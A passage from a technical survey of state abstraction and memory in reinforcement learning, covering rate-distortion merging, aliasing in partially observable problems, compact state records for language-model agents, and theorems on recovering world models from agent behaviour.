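1. Work out how often the encoder uses each abstract pair $z$, written $\pi(z)$.
2. Reassign every original pair $x$, choosing $z$ with probability proportional to $\pi(z)\,e^{-\beta d(x,\,g(z))}$. This favours abstract pairs that are already popular and whose representatives are close to $x$.
3. For each abstract pair, choose as its representative the original pair with the smallest average distance to those assigned to it.

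The method stops when the total hardly changes. It reduces to exact bisimulation or an exact homomorphism when no distortion is allowed and the encoder is deterministic. It becomes ordinary clustering by distance when $\beta$ is very large and the number of abstract pairs is fixed.

Rosas tested the method on three small problems, raising $\beta$ as learning progressed. Four Rooms is a grid in which the agent walks to the centre of one of four rooms. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key to open the door to the goal. The table gives the fraction of state-action pairs that remain under each method. For the adaptive method, the number of remaining pairs is an effective number, 2 to the power of the number of bits, measured when the policy first became optimal.

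| Problem | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rate-distortion | States × actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 × 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 × 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 × 0.357 |

Bisimulation merges nothing in any of the three problems. The rate-distortion method can compress further than either exact standard and still produce an optimal policy because it may distort values in ways that don't change the best action. Most of the compression in Taxi comes from the actions, since Pickup and Putdown are useful in only a few states. Taxi is also the problem where coarse abstractions performed badly, and the policy improved only once the agent kept a relatively large amount of information. This fits the sudden collapse that Abel and colleagues saw.

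A fourth problem tested how much information abstraction can discard as the problem grows. An operator looks after a ring of $N$ computers, each more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, and can reboot one at a time. Each computer is either working or down, so there are $2^N$ states. As $N$ rose from 2 to 7, the operator needed a shrinking fraction of the full information to reach 99% of the reference return. The abstract states mostly recorded local patterns of failure, such as how often each combination of working and failed computers occurred among three adjacent ones.

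The formula controls only the average distortion. If every state has equal weight, the distortion in the worst state can be as large as the average times the number of states. In Rosas's 501-state version of Taxi, an average of 0.01 allows a distortion of 5 in a single state.

Rosas also calculated every distance exactly from known transition probabilities. Comparing each of Taxi's 3,006 state-action pairs with every other takes about 4.5 million comparisons, which is far more work than solving the problem directly. Like Abel and colleagues' experiments, Rosas's experiments don't show that merging saves effort. In larger problems, deep reinforcement learning systems train neural networks to match bisimulation metrics, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* notes.

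## Distinctions that the current observation does not show

A taxi driver can ignore the destination on the way to a pickup if it will still be on display once the passenger is aboard. If a dispatcher reads it out only once over the radio, the driver has to remember it. The agents described so far didn't need to remember anything, because they saw the whole state at every step and a designer chose which parts to ignore. An agent that sees less has to act on a summary of its past, and that summary may need to keep distinctions that don't yet affect its actions.

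### How merging makes the past matter

In an MDP, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Cells don't always have this Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states (1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4) and two actions, $a$ and $b$. In state 1, action $a$ leads to 2a and action $b$ leads to 2b. Taking $a$ in 2a gives no reward and leads to 3, while taking $a$ in 2b gives a reward of 1 and leads to 4.

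Suppose we merge 2a and 2b into a cell called 2. The chance of reaching 3 from that cell now depends on what the agent did one step earlier:

$$P(3 \mid \text{cell } 2, a, \text{previous action } a) = 1, \qquad P(3 \mid \text{cell } 2, a, \text{previous action } b) = 0.$$

The reward depends on the earlier action in the same way. A planner can still build an MDP from the cells by averaging over 2a and 2b. In the resulting MDP, with equal weights, action $a$ in the cell gives an expected reward of ½ and leads to 3 half the time. These averages never apply to the agent, because its first action determines whether it is in 2a or 2b. The MDP also doesn't show what the first action achieves, because $a$ and $b$ both lead from state 1 to the same cell.

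Remembering one action fixes this, since an agent that knows how it entered the cell knows which state it is in. Memory would also help the agent in Jong and Stone's four-state example, which went Right at the start because it couldn't tell the rich state from the poor one. If it remembered its first move, it would learn that the second step is worth 3 after Left and 1 after Right, and it would go Left.

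An abstraction can lose the Markov property without harm, because Hutter's bound on the value loss requires only that the action values within each cell be close. In the five-state example, however, they differ by at least 1, which is the whole reward.

### Two rooms that look the same

Often the agent's sensors merge states without anyone choosing to. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state. Aliasing occurs when states that require different actions produce the same observation.

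Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use a two-state example to show how much reward an agent can lose through aliasing. The states are like two rooms that look identical from inside. Action A always takes the agent to the first room, and action B always takes it to the second. The agent earns 1 each time it changes rooms and loses 1 each time it stays. The table gives the total reward with $\gamma = 0.9$.

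| Policy | What the agent needs to know | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | nothing | −8 at best |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | nothing | 0 on average |
| Do the opposite of the last action | its last action | 8 at worst |
| Always change rooms | which room it is in | 10 |

An agent that always chooses A stays in the first room forever once it is there. Its total reward is $1 - 0.9/(1-0.9) = -8$ if it starts in the second room and −10 if it starts in the first. The best policy changes rooms at every step and earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

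As in the corridor whose two ends shared a cell, the gap between the action values is much smaller than the possible loss. In each room the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 8, but an agent that can't tell the rooms apart repeats the mistake and loses 18 in total.

An agent that alternates between A and B has to guess its first action. If the guess is wrong, it receives $-1$ and then 1 at every later step, for a total of $-1 + 9 = 8$. Remembering the last action therefore cuts the loss from 18 to at most 2. This works because each action leads to a known room, so after one step the agent can tell which room it is in from its last action.

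### Acting at random

The coin toss does better than either fixed action. This could not happen in an MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its expected reward at every step after the first is $-(2p-1)^2$. This is zero for a fair coin and negative for any other $p$, because an agent that favors one action stays in the same state more often than it moves.

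The best mixture of actions can be uneven. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe a three-state problem with uninformative observations in which the agent should take one of its two actions about 39% of the time.

Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2018) show in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies* that if an observation can come from at most $k$ states, some optimal memoryless policy mixes at most $k$ actions in response to it. With $k = 1$ the observation identifies the state, and the agent needs no randomness there. They warn that the actions to mix may not be the ones the agent would choose if it knew the state. If those actions are disastrous in the wrong state, the agent may do better with a cautious action that is best in none of the possible states.

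Randomness is still a poor substitute for information, since the coin earns 0 where an informed agent earns 10. In another of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent walks along an endless row of numbered squares. On squares 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time, it must choose action 0 to move forward and earn 1. On all other squares it must choose action 1. A wrong choice costs 1 and sends it back to the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best fixed rule from observations to actions earns about 4.0, and in simulations, adding randomness made almost no difference. An agent that ignores its observations but counts its steps can earn 10 by following a fixed schedule of actions.

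Sinha and Mahajan also prove that an agent whose rule may change from one step to the next gains nothing by randomizing. In the two rooms, for instance, such an agent can plan the sequence A, B, A, B in advance.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory often do fairly well, but that Littman proved finding the best one is NP-hard. Aliasing can also make "best" ambiguous. An MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but Singh and colleagues describe a problem in which two states look the same and the right action in one is wrong in the other, with payoffs of 100 and −100. No policy is best from both, so the designer has to decide how much each starting state counts. Singh and colleagues recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which in the problems they consider doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

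### What a memory has to contain

An agent could avoid all these problems by keeping its complete history of observations and actions, but the history grows with every step. Most agents therefore keep an agent state $z_t$, which they update from the latest action and observation:

$$z_{t+1} = u(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

A common choice is to keep the last few observations. This is easy to build, but it fails whenever something important happened before the earliest observation kept.

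The classical choice is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. A standard test problem, Tiger, illustrates this. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a hint about the tiger's location, opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Suppose each hint is right 85% of the time and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start.

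| Hints so far | Chance that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

While the agent is only listening, its belief depends on how many more hints it has heard for one side than for the other. It can therefore store the histories "left, right" and "right, left" as the same memory. Tiger also illustrates the point about caution. The agent should start by listening, although it would never listen if it knew where the tiger was.

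A belief state keeps everything that could help the agent act, but updating it requires an exact model of the environment. An agent that is still learning how its environment works doesn't have one. Even with a model, the calculations can be too much for a robot's on-board computer.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, set out what a summary must do without requiring it to be a belief. An agent state is an information state if it meets two conditions for every history $h_t$ and action $a$:

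1. It determines the expected reward: $E[r_t \mid h_t, a] = \bar R(z_t, a)$.
2. It determines the chances of its own next value: $P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a) = \bar P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a)$.

This is the one-step standard applied to histories. An agent can plan as if the information state $z_t$ were the state of an MDP, and the resulting policy is as good as any that uses the complete history. The belief state is an information state, but much smaller summaries may be too. In the two rooms, the last action is an information state from the second step on.

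A designer can verify the second condition indirectly by checking that the agent state determines the probability of each possible next observation. This is enough because the update rule computes $z_{t+1}$ from the observation, and it is more practical because the agent sees the observations.

An approximate information state meets both conditions with small errors. Suppose that the predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ and that at most a share $\delta$ of the probability is on the wrong next agent state. If $\Delta_V$ is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the planner's solution, the value loss is at most

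$$\frac{2(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\Delta_V)}{1-\gamma}.$$

At each step the planner misjudges the reward by up to $\varepsilon$ and the value of what follows by up to $\gamma\delta\Delta_V$. As in the proof for merging on action values, these errors add up over time and count twice. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. Both errors concern quantities that an agent can estimate from experience, so it can try to learn a good summary without finding out what the hidden states are.

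### Which histories must stay apart

An information state predicts rewards, but an agent that only has to carry out an existing policy doesn't need to predict them. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues study robots in this position. Such a robot has to distinguish histories that require different actions, but it may never need to work out the state of the world.

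An agent's memory must keep a distinction that matters now or at any later time when the agent can't observe it again. The agent therefore can't always merge histories that call for the same action now. Suppose a taxi's dispatcher reads out one of four destinations, only once, before the pickup. All four call for the same moves until the pickup, but if the taxi merges its four possible memories at that stage, it won't know where to take the passenger.

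Two histories can therefore share a memory if the policy takes the same action after both and keeps doing so whenever the same observations follow both. Sakcak and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every policy has a unique smallest internal system that can carry it out. They separate this from the harder requirement that the memory also be enough to find the policy, much as McCallum separated expressing an optimal policy from learning it.

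Computer scientists have long used a similar rule for automata. Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two input strings can lead to the same state if no continuation would make the machine accept one and reject the other. Merging all such strings gives the smallest machine that accepts the same inputs. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a counterpart for agents that have at most $m$ memory states and act for $T$ steps. Two histories of the same length are equivalent if, for every such agent, future observations have the same probabilities after both. Merging equivalent histories gives a model that is exact for all these agents, and no other exact model built from histories has fewer classes. Allowing agents more memory can split classes but never merge them.

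The guarantee covers any objective that depends only on what the agent observes and does. The reward in Tiger depends on where the tiger is, which the agent may never observe. Only an approximate bound therefore applies, and Nixon acknowledges that it is too loose to be informative for Tiger. The rule may also keep more distinctions than a policy needs, since it separates histories that lead to different observations even if the same actions are appropriate after each.

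Nixon's test results suggest that exact merging may do little to shrink a problem. With ten steps, Tiger has 2,047 possible observation histories, and the smallest exact model for agents with one memory state and a clock has 1,024 classes. The whole reduction comes from merging the 1,024 complete histories, which have no future steps in which to differ, into one class. The 1,023 unfinished histories all remain separate. Finding the best policy took about one second in the original problem and 20 minutes in the merged one.

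Without a clock, an agent with one memory state can only repeat the same action, and the number of classes drops to 56. Merging histories that agree on the number of hints for each side gives the same number. Agents with a clock also need the order of the hints, because they may open a door partway through, which makes the earlier hints out of date.

### Replacing a language model's history with a short record

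Software agents built on large language models (LLMs) usually add each observation and action to a growing text, which the model reads in full before choosing its next action. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, asked how much of this text an agent needs. They kept the model fixed, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and replaced the history with a short record. After every step, a Python program computes a new record from the old one, the last action and the new observation. The agent keeps nothing else from earlier steps, though it still sees the task instruction.

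A record counts as sufficient if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as it does with its full history. It must also use fewer tokens, the word fragments that language models read, than the simple program the search starts with. The search ranks the programs that pass, favoring a higher success rate and a shorter input. An extra 100 tokens per step lowers a program's ranking as much as a loss of 5 percentage points in success rate.

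This criterion is looser than the standards for merging states because it doesn't require the agent to choose the same actions or preserve any action values. Chittepu and colleagues chose it because many tasks can be done in several ways and because they treat the language model as a black box. But a record that passes is known to suffice only for the agent they tested it with.

The search for a program works as follows:

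1. Start with a program that simply accumulates the history, and run the agent with it on a set of training tasks.
2. Ask GPT-5.6 Luna to revise one of the better programs found so far, or to combine two of them.
3. Test the new program. If it fails the criterion, ask the model to compare its episodes with full-history ones and work out what information was missing, then revise the program. Allow up to three such repairs.
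4. Add the best version to the pool, and repeat from step 2.

The model's first program met the criterion in only two of ten task families. Over the ten searches, the best program found so far improved 26 times, and 16 of those improvements came only after a repair.

Six of the families come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and four from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Each family got its own program. The table compares agents on tasks that were not used in the search. Success rates are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the model's mean number of input tokens per step.

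| Task family | Test tasks | Success, full history | Success, short record | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 47 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 281 → 82 (−71%) |
| Look in Light | 19 | 98.2% | 100% | 296 → 247 (−17%) |
| Clean & Place | 46 | 69.6% | 73.2% | 519 → 245 (−53%) |
| Heat & Place | 27 | 77.8% | 85.2% | 555 → 172 (−69%) |
| Cool & Place | 34 | 74.5% | 72.5% | 561 → 167 (−70%) |
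| Two Objects | 29 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 430 → 402 (−7%) |
| Lifespan | 12 | 86.1% | 91.7% | 260 → 136 (−48%) |
| Forces | 12 | 63.9% | 69.4% | 394 → 412 (+5%) |
| Classification | 16 | 43.8% | 45.8% | 395 → 169 (−57%) |
| Genetics | 12 | 69.4% | 86.1% | 401 → 247 (−38%) |

The success rate over all 254 test tasks was 1.7 percentage points higher with the short record (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), which is consistent with anything from a small loss to a modest gain.

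Results for single families are much less certain. With 12 tasks, one more success raises the rate by 8 points, and the model's answers vary between runs. The Forces family gives a direct measure of this noise. Its program keeps the last 40 steps and episodes end after 40 steps, so the two agents receive the same information. The full-history agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in its three runs. The confidence interval also excludes variation between searches, because the researchers ran only one search per family, and a second might have found better or worse programs.

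Forces and Two Objects barely compress because the search produced only a plain list of recent steps. Their programs have 18 and 10 lines, compared with 165 to 428 for the others. These tasks may need most of their history, or a short search may have missed a better record. The method can't be used to determine which, because it can't prove that a record is as small as possible.

### What the records contain

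The other eight programs turn text into a few named fields. In Pick & Place, the agent must find an object and put it somewhere. The record holds the agent's location, what it is carrying, where the target is, which places it has searched, which remain, and the current phase of the task. Once the program detects the target, it clears the list of places still to search. The search area no longer matters then, just as the passenger's starting point no longer matters in Taxi after the pickup. The Lifespan record lists each living thing, its stage of development, and whether the agent has inspected it at that stage. The Classification record lists what is in each flower pot and keeps only the latest six facts and ten milestones.

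To find out which fields the agent needs, Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time from the language model while the program kept updating the complete record.

| Hidden fields | Change in success (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the task | −36.1 | −42.3 to −29.7 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 | −36.6 to −22.1 |
| Places already explored | −29.1 | −35.6 to −22.7 |
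| Objects and containers | −15.5 | −20.3 to −10.6 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 | −17.1 to −2.9 |
| Inventory | −8.5 | −12.8 to −4.3 |
| Current location | −5.2 | −9.7 to −0.8 |
| Target or goal | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.1 |

The most striking failure was on Clean & Place, where success fell from 73% to 4% when the researchers hid the fields that record which objects are clean. The agent found the object and cleaned it, then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps, because it could no longer tell a clean object from a dirty one.

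The goal fields make no measurable difference because the task instruction already contains the goal. Yet the model mentions them more than any other field in its reasoning on the household tasks, where they account for 22.8% of all mentions. Progress fields account for only 2.4%, although hiding them hurts performance most. How often an agent mentions a piece of information is therefore a poor measure of whether the agent needs it.

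### Comparison with summaries and recent history

Keeping only the last few steps is a simpler way to shorten a history. Chittepu and colleagues gave this method about as many tokens as the short record, and it succeeded 10.0 points less often (interval 5.9 to 13.9). The gap was widest in Pick & Place, at 25.5 points, where the agent could keep only two steps of history and lost track of where it had looked. In Genetics, recent history and the short record both reached 86.1%, compared with 69.4% for the full history, so any gain over the full history there may come from giving the model less to read rather than from careful selection.

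Another baseline has a language model summarize the older part of the history whenever the history grows too long. In a single run with these summaries, the agent completed 184 of the 254 tasks, compared with 207 with the short record and 204 with the full history. Summaries led to better results than the short record only in the Classification family. They were shorter in some families, but the token counts don't include the work of writing them. The Python programs need no language model while the agent is acting.

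A method called ACON goes further and learns instructions for writing good summaries. The short record had a higher success rate than ACON in eight of the ten task families, but this comparison is less reliable. ACON's reported success rates on the household tasks are all multiples of one twelfth, and four of the six are impossible with the stated numbers of test tasks. For example, no whole number of successes in 27 tasks rounds to 25%. ACON was probably tested on 12 tasks per family, in which case chance could account for much of the difference.

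The programs seem to depend less on the particular model than we would expect from the criterion. When the researchers gave the household programs unchanged to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, its success was 1.5 points lower than with its full history (interval −5.9 to +2.5).

The search for a Pick & Place program used 2 million tokens to write and criticize programs, plus 768 practice episodes. The program saves 199 tokens per step, so the agent would have to take about 10,000 steps to recover the 2 million tokens alone.

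In long tasks, the reduction in input makes up for the work of the search sooner, because a full history keeps growing while the record stays about the same size. The researchers also tested an agent that looks for an object in a grid of nine rooms, with up to 576 steps per episode. Its record tracks the agent's position and heading, where it last saw the target, nearby doors and recent failed moves. The mean input fell by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218. The difference in success was not statistically significant ($p = 0.18$), but with only 50 test episodes, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

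## How the required distinctions grow with the number of goals

An agent that has to wash objects needs to know which ones are clean, as the failures in Clean & Place showed, but an agent that only has to move them does not. Whether a distinction matters depends on the goal, so an agent that may face several goals needs every distinction that any of them requires.

### Combining two goals

A robot moves on a three-by-three grid using the actions North, South, East, West and Stay. One goal is to reach the middle column as quickly as possible and remain there. Another is to do the same for the middle row. Each entry in the table gives a best action for the column goal, followed by a best action for the row goal.

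| | West column | Middle column | East column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | East, South | Stay, South | West, South |
| Middle row | East, Stay | Stay, Stay | West, Stay |
| Bottom row | East, North | Stay, North | West, North |

The robot needs three cells for the column goal alone, one for each column, and three for the row goal alone, one for each row. A single abstraction for both goals can put two squares in the same cell only if they are in the same column and the same row, so each of the nine squares needs its own cell. The resulting partition is the common refinement of the first two, which is the coarsest partition that is finer than both.

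Having two goals is different from having one goal that combines them. If the robot's only goal is to reach the centre square, five cells are enough, one for each action, because two moves are equally good in each corner and the robot can take either. A single goal needs at most $m$ cells for $m$ actions, so the common refinement for $g$ goals can have up to $m^g$ cells, though never more than there are states. Three goals could divide Taxi's 500 states into at most $6^3 = 216$ cells, so separating every state would take at least four goals.

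A new goal doesn't always add cells. Once the passenger is aboard, each of Taxi's four destinations can be treated as a separate goal. On the four squares at the bottom middle of the map, North is optimal for all four destinations, so those squares can share a cell. A fifth goal, such as parking on one of those squares, would split them.

An agent that knows its current goal can switch between small abstractions, using columns for one goal and rows for the other. The common refinement matters for anything a designer must decide before knowing the goal, such as which sensors to install or what to store in memory.

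### How much one optimal policy reveals

Cells are one way to measure what a goal requires, and another is how much a good policy reveals about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates this for a single goal in environments with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. An observer who starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of transition probabilities gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment by learning which policy is optimal.

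The proof goes as follows:

1. A deterministic policy picks one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ policies.
2. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. To see this, take two policies and an environment in which one of them is optimal. In every state where they disagree, swap the effects of their two actions. The other policy now behaves exactly as the optimal one did, so it is optimal in the altered environment. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so the two policies have equal shares.
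3. Ties have probability zero. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where the difference isn't zero.
4. The optimal policy therefore picks out one of $m^n$ equally likely regions, which takes $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits.

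For example, suppose a world has two states, home and away, and an agent with two actions earns 1 for every step at home. In each state, the optimal policy takes the action more likely to lead home. Learning this policy gives 2 bits of information, one for which action is better in each state. It doesn't reveal whether the two actions' chances of leading home are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50.

For an environment of Taxi's size, with 500 states and six actions, the formula gives about 1,292 bits. Such an environment has $500 \times 6 \times 500 = 1.5$ million transition probabilities, so the policy contains less than a thousandth of a bit for each one.

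In Taxi, a plain list that assigns each of the 500 states to one of six cells also takes about 1,292 bits. Even when there are few cells, it can take a lot of information to specify which states belong in each.

How much it takes depends on what the states have in common, and the uniform prior assumes that they have nothing in common. Under this prior, learning what East does on one square gives no clue to what it does on the next. In Upworld, where "up" is best in all 40 states, the optimal policy would count as $40 \log_2 3 \approx 63$ bits, as much as a policy with no pattern at all. An observer who already expected one of the three actions to be best everywhere would gain only about 1.6 bits. Taxi itself has probability zero under the uniform prior, because nearly all its transition probabilities are exactly zero. (Its penalties also depend on the action, which the theorem doesn't allow.)

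Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions in individual states. The extension still excludes worlds in which "East" means the same thing from one square to the next. They also show that $n \log_2 m$ is an upper bound under every prior, so shared structure can only lower the figure.

### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

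More goals of this kind may reveal nothing new. In the two-state world, every reward that favours home has the same optimal policy, and every reward that favours away has the opposite one. An observer who knows one of these policies can work out the other, so the total stays at 2 bits however many reward functions the agent can handle.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use goals that make an agent compare a probability with a threshold. They prove that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of these goals, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. The theorem has four assumptions:

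- The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees them fully, and it can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent is deterministic. It receives a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and its history.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Each sub-goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. The depth $d$ of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.
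- For every goal up to depth $d$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

We can illustrate the procedure with Jong and Stone's noisy grid, where an attempt to go East succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose an observer who doesn't know this probability picks a square and gives the agent a goal that involves trying to go East from that square 20 times, returning to it after each attempt. The agent can achieve the goal either by first going North and then succeeding in at most $r$ attempts, or by first going South and then succeeding in more than $r$. The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first move shows which result it treats as more likely.

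| Threshold $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.80 | South |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.63 | South |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.41 | North |
| 17 | 0.79 | 0.21 | North |

As the observer raises $r$ from zero, an optimal agent switches from South to North at $r = 16$, which gives the correct estimate of $16/20 = 0.8$. The observer needs only the first move for each threshold and doesn't have to watch any attempts.

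A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose an option that is half as likely as the better one. The switch can then come at 15, 16 or 17, so the estimate lies between 0.75 and 0.85. In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first move uses one, so 20 attempts give a goal of depth 41. For $p = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is about 0.13. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. To lower the bound to 0.05 for the same $p$, the observer needs goals of depth 129 if the agent is optimal and 1,281 if $\delta = 0.9$.

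The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If a transition has a probability below about 3.4%, it most likely never happens in 20 attempts, so an optimal agent makes the same choices as if the transition were impossible.

The theorem also requires goals that extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without revealing any transition probability. They argue that if all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any given transition.

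In the experiment, agents learned about a random environment with 20 states and five actions by wandering through it. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But all these agents built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test agents that learned without building a model.

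### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that tosses a coin for its first move always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but an observer learns nothing from its choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an observer can still recover the probabilities from a randomized agent if $\delta$ is below ½. The observer looks for the threshold at which the agent's more frequent first move changes. The error bound is larger than for a deterministic agent, at about 0.21 instead of 0.10 with $p = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.2$ and 20 attempts.

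Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. In the noisy-grid test, the goals "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" together cover all $2^{20}$ (about a million) sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes offers the agent only two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. When the true probability of success is 0.8, an optimal agent prefers seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) to one failure (0.20), but prefers one failure to eight successes in a row (0.17). These two choices imply that the probability of success is between 0.797 and 0.812.

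The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, the agent can act at random, because it will eventually make all 20 attempts and the goal has no deadline. The right first move depends only on $p$ and the threshold.

This works because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, and every state produces the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect success and nobody can recover them from the agent's behaviour. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

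*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies tests in which an agent bets on whether certain observations will follow a given series of actions. The agent only has to do well on average. Different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so doing well doesn't generally reveal the true transition probabilities. But to do well, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes between histories when the tests have clearly different answers after them.

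### What recovering a model proves

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem supports this if having a model means having enough information to reconstruct one. For example, an agent could store a vast table of the right first move for every goal, and an observer could work out the unlisted transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show what the agent uses this information for, or that it plans with a model.

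The term "world model" adds to the confusion. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), researchers use it for everything from learned simulators to video generators, and a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

The theorem also concerns only the states that the researcher includes. If the dish-washing robot has to succeed at every goal about its six states, some goals will be about wallpaper, and an observer could recover the 1% chance that the wallpaper changes. If all the goals are about plates, we can apply the same theorem to the three-state version. The observer then recovers how often scrubbing works but learns nothing about the wallpaper.

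So the theorem is compatible with capable agents ignoring some distinctions. An agent needs all the distinctions in the description when its goals depend on all of them, but as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals don't depend on. The proof uses only some of the goals up to depth $d$, but it needs some for each transition. With 20 attempts, an environment of Taxi's size would require about 30 million goals, 20 for each of 1.5 million probabilities. An agent that only delivers passengers has a far smaller variety of goals.

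Richens and colleagues note that even a complete set of transition probabilities generally doesn't determine which of two variables influences the other when both change at the same step. An agent may need to know this to cope with a changed environment, even if it doesn't need it to pursue new goals in the original one.

### Models that are right for selected goals

Between one goal and every possible goal, an agent needs a model that is accurate in some respects and can be wrong in others. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. They start from a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent for these sets if, for every policy $\pi$ and function $v$ in them, both models give the same result in every state for

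$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

This is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The models may predict different next states, as long as their averages are equal.

For example, suppose a button takes the agent to room A or room C with equal probability. One goal gives rooms A, B and C the values 10, 5 and 0. A false model in which the button always leads to room B predicts the correct average value, 5, so the agent can use it for this goal without misjudging the button. A second goal gives the rooms the values 0, 10 and 0. The false model predicts an average of 10, but the true average is 0. Any model that gives the right averages for both goals must give A and C probability ½ each, so two goals are enough to determine the true probabilities here.

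For a single goal, the model is good enough if it gives the correct rewards and, for every state and action, the correct average of $V^*$ over the next states. $V^*$ then satisfies the model's Bellman equation, and with a discount factor below 1 a planner will find it. In an environment of Taxi's size with known rewards, the model has to get 3,000 averages right instead of 1.5 million probabilities. As with exact abstractions, though, the designer doesn't know $V^*$ in advance.

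Every policy or function that we add to the sets either rules out some models or makes no difference. Grimm and colleagues measure how quickly this happens. If the policies cover all $m$ actions and there are $k$ value functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others, the number of dimensions in which a model with the correct rewards can still vary is at most

$$nm(n-k).$$

In Taxi, each new value function lowers this bound by 3,000. At $k = 500$ the bound reaches zero, and only the true model remains. A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds no requirement, so a hundred goals with similar values might constrain the model less than ten very different ones.

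Value equivalence matters most when the agent can't represent the true model. Models are usually trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can produce a model that gives wrong values, even when the agent could have represented one that gives the right values. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such training may devote effort to aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

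### Carrying an abstraction to new tasks

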